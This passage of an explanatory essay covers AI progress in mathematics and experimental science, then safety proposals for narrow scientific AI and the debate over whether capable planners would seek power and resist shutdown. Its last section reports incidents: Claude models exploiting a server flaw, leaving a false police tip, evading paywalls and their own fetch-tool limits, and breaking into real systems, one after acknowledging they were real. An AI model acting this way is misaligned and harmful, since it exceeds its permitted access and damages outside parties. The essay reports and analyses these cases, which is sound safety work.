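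In each of these, the mathematician has to judge whether an unfinished attempt is making progress, which Gowers calls having a "nose". In AlphaGo's terms, the models had a strong policy and a weak value estimate. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one. These claims sounded promising at first, but after five of them he saw no obvious progress. He suspected that models learn this skill poorly from published proofs, which leave out the wrong turns, and that models fast enough to explore dead ends have less need to avoid them. Training might help if it penalized a model for exploring too many dead ends or for taking answers from the literature.

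Gowers warned that his essay would date quickly, and some of it has. He reasoned that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, they would already have produced a flood of results because they work so fast. OpenAI's October release was such a flood, and most of it was proofs. The two strongest results on the zeta function since then are also theorems rather than counterexamples.

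Language models may also have learned to judge which ideas are promising sooner than Gowers expected. In Anthropic's August project on the zeta function, Claude's coordinator turned a failed construction into a successful count by working out what had gone wrong, which is very close to the method of guessing and correcting. But the project also went through hundreds of failed ideas. A model with excellent judgment would have skipped more of them, so the project also fits Gowers's picture of brute force.

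### Litt on uneven ability

In an interview with Epoch AI around the launch of its set of open problems, Litt said that models had not yet succeeded where creativity was required. He compared the open problems that models had solved to the easier Olympiad questions, and he doubted that models had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two.

Litt also found the models' ability very uneven. They were already better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code helps. In algebraic geometry and number theory, they mostly looked for the statement in the literature and added a step or two. A graduate student who knew as much would do far more with that knowledge. Litt warned against reading too much into this pattern, because mathematicians' abilities are uneven too and there were only three or four good models to compare.

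The warning was wise, because number theory has since produced the most impressive results. Mowshowitz reports that Litt called OpenAI's ten August results "a big deal". Litt's view of the main obstacle, also from the interview, has held up better. He thought models couldn't stay with a task that would take a person six months, and he expected good research to follow once they could. The long effort behind the Riemann hypothesis proof fits this view, although many of OpenAI's other results took only hours.

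### Credit as evidence of who had the idea

An idea can look original because readers don't know its source. Arguments over credit are therefore also arguments about what the models did.

The most bitter dispute concerns OpenAI's work on fluids. By Buckmaster's account, he and Alpöge had put all the drafts of their own work on the subject into Codex. He later learned that OpenAI had sent its first prompt on a related problem after information about their work had reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their sessions. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

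OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also points out that the two teams' proofs differ significantly, as do their exact results on the Euler equations. OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper on its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor.

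The human contribution could have reached the model in several ways. The use of a special force was already in published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The rumor revealed that the problem was within reach, which helps because models have sometimes given up when told that a problem is open. Training on the drafts would matter most, because the model could have learned an unpublished idea that no outsider would recognize. There is no evidence that this happened, but only OpenAI can check. Until it does, the Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of originality than the proof about zeta zeros, whose sources specialists can identify.

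Expert reviewers complained that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof relied on uncredited human work. Missing credit doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it can make the proof look more original than it is, because readers outside the specialty will tend to credit the model with inventing a method that the paper uses without a citation. In Sauer's case, everyone could see the papers behind the trick, so the remaining originality was easier to judge.

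### Whether people do anything else

Many people reply that human mathematicians recombine old ideas too, as in Sauer's remark about a small bag of tricks. Litt described a continuum between applying a well-known technique and inventing a new one, and said that invention is arguably "taking 100 different things and putting them together". He thought time was at least one ingredient. Mathematicians develop analogies and philosophies over months of work on a problem, though he wondered whether even these just compressed what they had read.

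Even the example Gowers uses for the highest grade fits this description. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, and the problem is how large one can be in an n-dimensional grid with three points along each side, or 3^n points in total. For years, the best upper limit was only slightly better than 3^n/n, and in 2016 a proof lowered it to about 2.756^n. In 1,000 dimensions, the old limit allows a cap set to contain almost one point in a thousand, and the new one allows fewer than one in 10^36. Gowers remembers the method as utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, yet it used polynomials to count points, as mathematicians had done on related problems for years.

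A model's proof can be original even if its parts are old. There are far too many ways to combine a hundred techniques for anyone to try them all, so choosing a combination that works takes insight. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's October papers, once they understood them.

The reply closes only part of the gap, though. The cap-set proof led to a flurry of work on what else its technique could do, and it seemed natural in hindsight. Gowers said he would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as that one did. The weaker zeta result surprised specialists that much but contained no new concept. The full proof may contain one, but it is 17 million lines of Lean, so it is hard to tell. Calegari's post ends by saying that the work on RH can now begin.

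### Telling recombination from new concepts

Gowers proposed giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models that had seen only part of the mathematical literature. One version is to train a model only on text from before 2016 and ask it about cap sets. If the model found the polynomial argument, it could not have copied it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because training on less text also makes a model worse at mathematics.

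OpenAI could also train a copy of its model with only the work of Sauer, Braun and Alpert removed from the training data, then give it the same two problems. If the copy reinvented the foliated object, that would be strong evidence that models can form concepts. If it failed, the original success would look more like transfer. The experiment would be expensive, and traces of the method in other papers could invalidate the result.

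Another option is to measure surprise. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play Move 37. A language model trained on mathematics up to some date could estimate how likely a mathematician was to try the key step of a later proof. A low probability alone would be weak evidence of originality, because nonsense is improbable too, but a correct step with a very low probability would be hard to explain as standard practice.

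The most convincing evidence would be mathematicians adopting a model's ideas. If they name an object that first appeared in a model's proof, define it in textbooks and use it on problems the model was never given, it is a new concept by any ordinary standard. They could apply the same test to questions, which is what Wolf wanted, by counting how many problems posed by models they choose to work on when they have good ones of their own.

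## Sciences where results must be tested by experiment

Lean can check a proof with very little computation. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Experimental science has no single equivalent of Lean. Researchers use computer predictions, which are fast but may be wrong, and quick laboratory tests, which produce real data but often measure a stand-in for the outcome they want. They can run only a few tests that measure that outcome directly.

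### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is the closest of these sciences to mathematics, because much of it consists of working out what a theory predicts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. One is to find the spacing of the streaks that first develop when a fluid flows over a flat plate. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a program can grade them.

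GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run code, for under $3 on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both solved 46, so they must have memorized many of the formulas that the problems rely on. Each agent ran only once, so a gap of three problems could be chance.

Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers agreed with Astra's. The answer key was a specialist's calculation that no proof checker like Lean's kernel had verified, so any error that Astra and the specialist shared would have gone unnoticed.

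All five agents in the test failed the same problem, which gave them a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. Inferring a law from data is closer to building a theory than to applying one, but the problem also involved some wordplay, so the failures are only limited evidence of a general weakness.

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, and they note that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They say this is because a concrete calculation comes late in the process, after somebody has built the theory, decided what to ask of it and turned the question into something computable. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard, and the problems agents propose dwell on details that people find dull. They say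 they can't quantify these impressions. Even a perfect calculation only shows what a theory predicts, so physicists still need an experiment to find out whether the theory is true.

### A million candidates a day or a hundred experiments a week

Suppose one in 100,000 candidate molecules does what a chemist wants. Testing candidates at random, a computer that could reliably test a million a day would find about ten good ones daily, but a laboratory that ran a hundred experiments a week would take about 19 years to find one. The computer could therefore manage without a heuristic for choosing candidates, though one would save time. The laboratory would need a heuristic that raised the hit rate a thousandfold just to find one good molecule a week.

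The obvious plan is to have a computer score a million candidates and a laboratory test a hundred of those it accepts. If ten of the million are good and the computer accepts half of them, the number of good candidates among the hundred tested depends almost entirely on how often the computer wrongly accepts a bad one.

| Bad candidates wrongly accepted | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Good ones expected in 100 experiments |
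|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | about 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | about 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | about 100 | 4.8 |

A predictor that correctly rejects 99.9% of the bad candidates would still give the laboratory only one success every two weeks.

Learning from scratch is even less practical. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and a laboratory running a hundred experiments a week would need more than 900 years to run that many. Experimental results are also noisy, so the laboratory has to use some of those hundred experiments to repeat earlier ones.

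### DNA strands that bind to proteins

In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) picked a problem with unusually cheap experiments. Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold up and bind to a target such as a protein. Testing a newly designed protein takes three to six weeks, partly because cells have to make it first. The team could buy and test about 1,000 DNA aptamers in ten days, for $1 to $3 each. Google's agents designed three rounds of aptamers for two target proteins and saw the results of each round before designing the next.

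| Target | Round 1 hits | Round 2 hits | Round 3 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0 of 167 | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |
| Myoglobin | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

In round 2, most of the myoglobin designs used a four-stranded DNA shape called a G-quadruplex. Without human help, an agent worked out from the raw data of tests against other proteins that these strands stuck to nearly anything. The agents then used other shapes for most of the designs in round 3.

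Some of the improvement may have come from better software, because the team gave the agents more specialized tools after the first round. Many of the hits may also be too weak to be useful. The completely new thrombin binders the team measured individually needed at least seven times as high a concentration as improved versions of known aptamers.

Cutts and colleagues also tested whether computer predictions could have replaced laboratory experiments. They measured how often each of 12 predictor scores ranked a myoglobin binder above a non-binder, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ten were right between 36% and 52% of the time. The other two reached 73% and 76%, but they measure only how well a strand folds and use no information about the protein. The test was fairly hard because the agents had already used two rounds of results to choose these candidates, which probably removed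 the easy distinctions. Still, a search guided by any of the ten weaker scores would have done no better than chance.

### Why AlphaFold needed no game tree

Prediction can replace an experiment when scientists have already done enough similar ones. The best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, far too many to try.

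AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without searching through possible shapes the way AlphaGo searches through moves. Its network takes in the protein's sequence of amino acids, along with related sequences from other species, and predicts where the atoms will be. The related sequences help because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. DeepMind trained the network on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to an experimental measurement.

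Biologists had already done the experiments. Measuring one structure could take months or years, but DeepMind could reuse the whole archive without repeating that work. Each structure also gave the network a complete answer to learn from, which is much more information than a win or a loss.

Few other problems have such an archive. Cutts and colleagues attribute the poor predictions for aptamers to a shortage of measured structures. They note that even protein predictors perform poorly on flexible parts of antibodies and on targets unlike those in their training data.

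### The dispute over 41 new materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which the company considered the most stable. The same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mixed and heated powders and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 17 days the A-Lab tried to make 58 predicted materials, and the team reported 41 successes.

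Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Many of the predicted crystals had two metals arranged in a regular order. The critics thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a known compound with the same metals mixed at random, which can give a very similar X-ray pattern. The calculations behind the predictions had ignored this kind of disorder. The Berkeley team accepted that a person could analyze the X-ray patterns better, but said its aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

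Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

The A-Lab made real powders, but its weak part was the software that judged them from measurements. An automated laboratory can therefore have a faulty checker, just as a computer search can.

### Thirty thousand recipes for one protein

Automated laboratories are older than language models. *Genesis* (2024) describes two robot scientists from Ross King's group. Adam worked out what certain yeast enzymes do, and Eve found that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the group has now added language models to Eve, which picks questions about yeast, recommends experiments and uses the results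 to revise its ideas.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have described a self-driving laboratory in more detail. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of the life sciences is repeating the cycle of experiment and revision, which such laboratories can speed up. The project aimed to reduce the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein made with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

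In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a lab in which GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein and robots tested them. GPT-5 chose 78 recipes for each plate, with four copies of each. A program rejected plates that the robots couldn't prepare, much as the rules of Go exclude illegal moves. The robots mixed the ingredients and then measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six months and 29,527 recipes, the cost was $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 that the team calculated from the best published recipe.

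GPT-5's background knowledge made the search more efficient. GPT-5 suggested several of the published recipe's key ingredients before the team showed it the paper containing that recipe.

People loaded the machines and also changed the experiment. In the first round, results from copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions to make the robots' measurements more accurate. After the third round they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, then gave GPT-5 the paper and internet access. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the experiment can't show which of these changes was responsible. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) covers laboratories that run around the clock, so remote repairs are apparently common too.

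Even the physical measurement was an imperfect proxy for how much protein a recipe would make under other conditions. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per liter in small tubes that people filled by hand, but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because the liquid in the tubes gets more oxygen. Another recipe did equally well in the tubes but made more than twice as much as the cheapest one in the plates. A search that ranks recipes by their yield in plates could therefore discard the one that works best in tubes. The team also optimized for only one protein, so its recipes may not be the best for others.

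### Hypotheses tested on cells

Google's Co-Scientist proposes explanations and treatments for people to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and compare them in a tournament. Winning hypotheses gain rating points, as chess players do. These ratings resemble AlphaGo's value estimates, which were trained on the results of games, except that language models decide which hypothesis wins, so no final result corrects the ratings.

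The ratings rose as Co-Scientist spent more time on each of 203 research goals. But when experts ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 goals, its average rank was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

The laboratory results are better evidence. Some of the existing drugs that Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukemia, alone or in combination, killed leukemia cells in a dish. For liver scarring, it suggested treatment targets, and treatments aimed at them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In a third test, researchers asked it to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it, so Co-Scientist could not have looked it up. It gave the same explanation, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. However, the researchers had chosen a question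 they knew had an interesting answer.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that experts guided the leukemia work and chose which suggestions to test, and that killing cells in a dish doesn't show that a drug helps patients. Fully automatic cycles of discovery that include physical tests are rare. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found nine systems that complete the whole cycle. Seven use a check that a computer can run, and physical experiments had independently validated only one, a materials system from 2020.

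### A lung drug reaches phase 3

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. To treat it, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it, rentosertib. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from identifying the target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months. A first safety trial with 78 healthy volunteers followed.

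*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the next trial, in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in those taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those taking the placebo. This is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages a lot. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval.

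Most drugs fail along this path. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites figures from the FDA, the US drug regulator, that about 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% of those get past phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get past phase 3. Multiplying these rates gives 6% or 7% for all three phases. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. People disagree about which drugs count as discovered or designed by AI. The candidate closest to approval, zasocitinib, came from both machine learning and physics simulations.

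A phase 3 trial takes one to four years, so patients would still be waiting for rentosertib even if AI had designed it in an afternoon.

### Can better models shorten the wait?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast it transforms society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Their first test of open-ended work had leading agents write papers on AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

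The contrast between near-perfect calculations and poor taste in TheoPhysEval fits this view. But measuring the gap once doesn't show that it is growing. That would take repeated tests of both kinds of work, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run.

Some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues, who use medicine as one of their examples, agree that trials take years but want to know what could make them faster, such as more testing by computer or different regulatory institutions.

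Institutions can't remove all of the delay, though. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A trial that measures a drug's effects over a year also has to follow patients for a year.

Better models might still need far fewer experiments. A perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, so 20 such experiments can pick out one explanation from a million, well within the capacity of a laboratory that runs a hundred a week. This assumes that the right explanation is on the list, that the results are reliable, and that somebody can find experiments that split the list so evenly. Finding a useful molecule is harder, because one failure is little evidence about the other candidates unless a theory connects them. The aptamer agents had a simple theory that G-quadruplexes were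 the problem, which let them abandon most of a family of designs at once.

Better drugs would also allow smaller trials, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

Simulation could further reduce the need for experiments, as AlphaFold did for protein structures. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) simulates real laboratories for 52 tasks so that agents can practice designing experiments. The simulation returns the recorded result if the real laboratory has already run the experiment an agent requests, and otherwise it can only predict the result.

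So far, the case for fewer experiments is much stronger in the laboratory than in the clinic. It would be stronger still if each new generation of models reached the same laboratory goal with fewer experiments, or if predictors began to work on problems with little existing data, such as aptamers. Kapoor and colleagues' view would gain support if promising drug candidates multiplied while annual approvals hardly changed.

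Phase 3 trials will also be informative, but rentosertib's alone will be only weak evidence of whether AI-designed drugs pass more often. Suppose they pass phase 3 half the time, compared with a little over a quarter for other drugs. Success in any one trial would then be less than twice as likely as at the usual rate. Over 20 trials, we would expect about ten successes instead of five or six.

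## Whether a superhuman scientist could be a safe, narrow tool

AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any person, and nobody thinks it is dangerous. If a program could do science that well and stay as harmless, people could have new theorems and medicines with much less risk. Whether that is possible depends on what makes AlphaGo Zero harmless and how much of that carries over to science.

### Why a stronger Go program is no more dangerous

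AlphaGo can only place a stone or pass. Its search tree contains only board positions, so however long it searches, AlphaGo cannot find a plan to bribe the referee, copy itself to another computer or stop the engineers from switching it off. Its goal also concerns only the board, because nothing that happens elsewhere changes who wins.

AlphaGo Zero's strength and its danger are unrelated because search made it much stronger without giving it any new way to affect the world. Even if training had somehow given it the goal of hurting people, it could still only have chosen Go moves, which would not have hurt anyone.

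AlphaGo is limited in what it can affect, what it aims for and what it knows. Scientific systems vary widely in how much they share these limits.

| System | What it can affect directly | What it aims for | What it knows about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Stones on a board | Winning the game | Board positions |
| AlphaProof | Proof steps in Lean | A finished proof | Mathematics and code |
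| GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory | Recipes that robots mix | Cheaper protein | Much of what people have written |
| A general agent with web access | Any website that accepts its requests | Whatever the user asks | Much of what people have written |

People also read the output of a scientific system and act on it. A Go move is a choice among 362 options, so it can carry at most 8.5 bits of information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16.6 bits, so a thousand-token answer can carry about 16,600. But how the output is used matters more than its length. In Go, an output can only place a stone or pass, while a reader may follow written instructions without understanding their effects.

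### A scientist that knows nothing about people

Several researchers have proposed ways to build AI with scientific ability but without whatever would make it dangerous. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one called STEM AI, which leaves out knowledge of people. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a network is computing, to make sure the model never represents anything outside those problems.

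A model that has never learned how people think should be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger also suspects that learning to model agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

Hubinger acknowledges that a system that was as good as possible at solving STEM problems would probably still come into conflict with people, because controlling more resources would help it solve more problems. He hopes that training never produces such a system, and that the absence of people makes this easier to ensure. Keeping the model focused on science isn't quite enough either, because it could build a second model that does reason about the outside world. He suggests that developers could try to prevent the network from searching internally for the best action, or make sure that it judges each answer by a fixed standard rather than by its consequences.

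STEM AI also can't help with safety research, because it has no information about the people later systems are supposed to serve. Hubinger worries that STEM AI could produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build, without improving our understanding of how to make it safe.

### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that most studies of very advanced AI imagine it as a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposed thinking of it instead as a growing collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

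Developers would build a new service much as DeepMind built AlphaTensor, by choosing a problem, defining a search space and an objective, and running an optimization. These steps are also tasks, so services could do them too. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler equates general intelligence with the automated development of services. Together, the services could then do anything a general agent could do, and improve quickly, while each one stayed limited. Progress wouldn't depend on agents, though people could still build them.

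This should help because no single system needs a long-term aim or access to everything. The translator doesn't need access to the laboratory's robots, and it stops when the document is finished. The main difficulty is that customers may prefer an agent. Someone who wants to make money would rather ask one system to do it than manage a thousand services, so companies have a reason to build the agents that Drexler's design avoids.

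### A scientist that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, published a proposal with colleagues in 2025 for what they call a Scientist AI. It leaves out goals and actions but keeps knowledge of the world, including people. One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the data. Another answers questions by working out what each theory predicts and averaging the results:

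P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose a batch of cells died after receiving a drug. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the drug is toxic and 0.3 to the theory that the batch was contaminated. Another treated batch will die with probability 0.9 if the drug is toxic and 0.1 if it isn't. The system therefore predicts that the next treated batch will die with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. It has no goal that depends on whether the cells live, and no incentive to distort its answer.

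The same calculation could protect people from other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Suppose a theory with a probability of only 2% gives an action a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and the action is safe under every other theory. The overall risk is 1%, which is enough to block the action under any sensible limit. A system that used only its most probable theory would have estimated the risk as zero.

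Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a system. Its researchers have worked on training data that distinguishes "somebody claimed this" from "this is true", so that the model learns to predict facts instead of imitating the people who write about them. None of the major mathematical results of 2026 came from a system like this.

A predictor that only answers questions can also easily become part of an agent. If a program repeatedly queries it for the most informative experiment and a robot runs each one, the combined system plans and acts even though the predictor does neither. Besides not giving the predictor goals, developers would have to avoid this kind of loop or strictly limit it.

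### Only actions with a certificate

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a different approach in 2024, called "guaranteed safe AI". The system can be as capable and as opaque as its developers like, but it may not act without a proof that the action is safe. This requires a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system affects, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the proof that the proposed action meets that definition. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a program to develop the idea.

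For example, an AI might propose settings for an electricity grid that put a load of 80 + d on one power line, where d is the extra demand that day. The line can carry 100. If d is always between 0 and 15, the load never exceeds 95, and the verifier can approve the settings without information about how the AI found them or what it was trying to do. Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs in the same way.

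Such a proof covers only what the model of the world includes, so it doesn't rule out failures from causes the model omits, such as a falling tree. Engineers have good models of power lines, but nobody has a model of the human body good enough for a verifier to approve a new drug.

### Why hard science might require a dangerous system

The opposing argument is that difficult research requires general planning skills. Someone trying to cure a disease has to predict what will happen, notice what could go wrong, find money and equipment, and change the plan when an experiment fails. A system that can do all this for a cure can also do it for other outcomes. Most long projects also go better with more computing power and no interruptions, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire resources and resist being turned off, almost regardless of its final goal.

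Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued for this view longest. He took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for part of it, in an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI's abilities could "foom", or grow explosively. Hanson had expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge and many specialized components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go, yet was stronger and simpler than its predecessor. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any professional, without redesigning themselves.

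Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed world and that AlphaGo isn't a general intelligence. But he argued that if ability had to come slowly, field by field, from an economy of suppliers, progress in Go should have looked different.

Hanson replied that software has long included simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as those that sort lists or fit lines to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another good tool of this kind. But most useful software is a complicated combination of simple tools, where the details matter more than the overall design. He saw no reason to think that the next simple tool would let one team overtake everyone else across the whole economy. He thought the eventual complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence than AlphaGo Zero.

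This matters for safety because Drexler's collection of services depends on Hanson being partly right. If one simple design can learn every field, a company has little reason to build thousands of separate services.

### Ngo's middle position

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued the question at length with Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI. Rohin Shah summarized the exchange in the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022). Yudkowsky's case runs roughly like this:

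1. People will keep improving AI until it can make plans that change the world.
2. Such plans fail unless whatever makes them predicts consequences, spots obstacles and finds ways around them.
3. Developers select systems for impressive results, so they will eventually get systems that reason this way in general.
4. That selection does little to determine what the plans aim for, and most aims favor survival and power.

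Ngo pointed out that AI had met several "grand challenges", beginning with chess, with much less generality than people had thought necessary. He expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research. He thought AI could then, for a period, do valuable science, including research on its own safety, without being able or inclined to make long-term plans in the real world. He also suggested building systems that describe a plan but don't carry it out, and systems that put deference to their users ahead of any outcome.

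Ngo disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how closely the abilities are linked, though he did not think that every capable system would be safe. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky considered ideas like consequentialism (here, working backward from a desired outcome to the actions that would bring it about) useful for describing real systems, while Ngo thought they applied to the real world much less neatly.

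Yudkowsky answered that an AI good enough to make a real difference to safety research would almost certainly be dangerous already. He agreed that deferential systems were possible, but thought they would be harder to build and weaker, so somebody would build the other kind first. A plan can also be dangerous even if the AI that wrote it never acts, because people may carry out a plan with the wrong goal if they don't understand it.

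That last reply works better for some sciences than for others. Accepting a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't harm anyone, except perhaps through what the proof later makes possible. A design for a new molecule does nothing until somebody makes the molecule, which then acts on whatever it touches. So a system that only gives answers would be reasonably safe in pure mathematics, but much less safe in biology.

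### The solvers that arrived

The strongest solvers of 2026 are general language models with tools, and they produced most of the famous results. AlphaProof's tree search, the nearest thing to a STEM AI for mathematics, did far worse on Erdős problems than a simple loop around Gemini. This counts against the expectation that superhuman science would come from narrow systems, but it doesn't show that narrow systems couldn't have produced it. Companies had commercial reasons to invest in general models, which they can sell to everyone, and a Gemini trained without any text about people might have done nearly as well. AlphaFold also shows that narrow tools can lead the world when a good archive of data exists.

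Drexler's picture fits better than it first seems to. In Anthropic's August project on the zeta function, for example, a coordinator handed out bounded tasks to other agents. But all the agents were instances of Claude, so a flaw in one was likely to be in all of them, including those that checked the work. Services from different developers, trained on different data, would give more protection.

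Hanson and Yudkowsky each got something right. Models with one general design now write proofs, programs and laboratory recipes, often with only simple software around them, as Yudkowsky's side of the debate suggested. But these models learned from nearly all of human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero discarded. No team is far ahead of the others either, since OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within the same month. Yudkowsky later said that AI designs had turned out even simpler than he had argued, and that this made it more plausible that AI could remain for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

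By late 2026, AI had surpassed mathematicians on problems they had worked on for over a century, and it had not tried to take over. This is close to the period Ngo predicted. His expectation about generality was less accurate, because the models that did this can also write a business plan or break into a computer.

### A narrow task on the open internet

Scientific agents need information, and the easiest way to supply it is to connect them to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes what Claude did with such access. In some cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get around the limits on its own page-fetching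 tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Fortune reported that one of the forms was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders, where Claude Haiku 4.5 left a false tip that the site marked as spam. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

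Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents that had come to light earlier, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found none as severe. In the four incidents, the models had kept to the assigned exercise, had sometimes tried to stop, and had not hidden what they did. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater chance of harm and attacked anyway.

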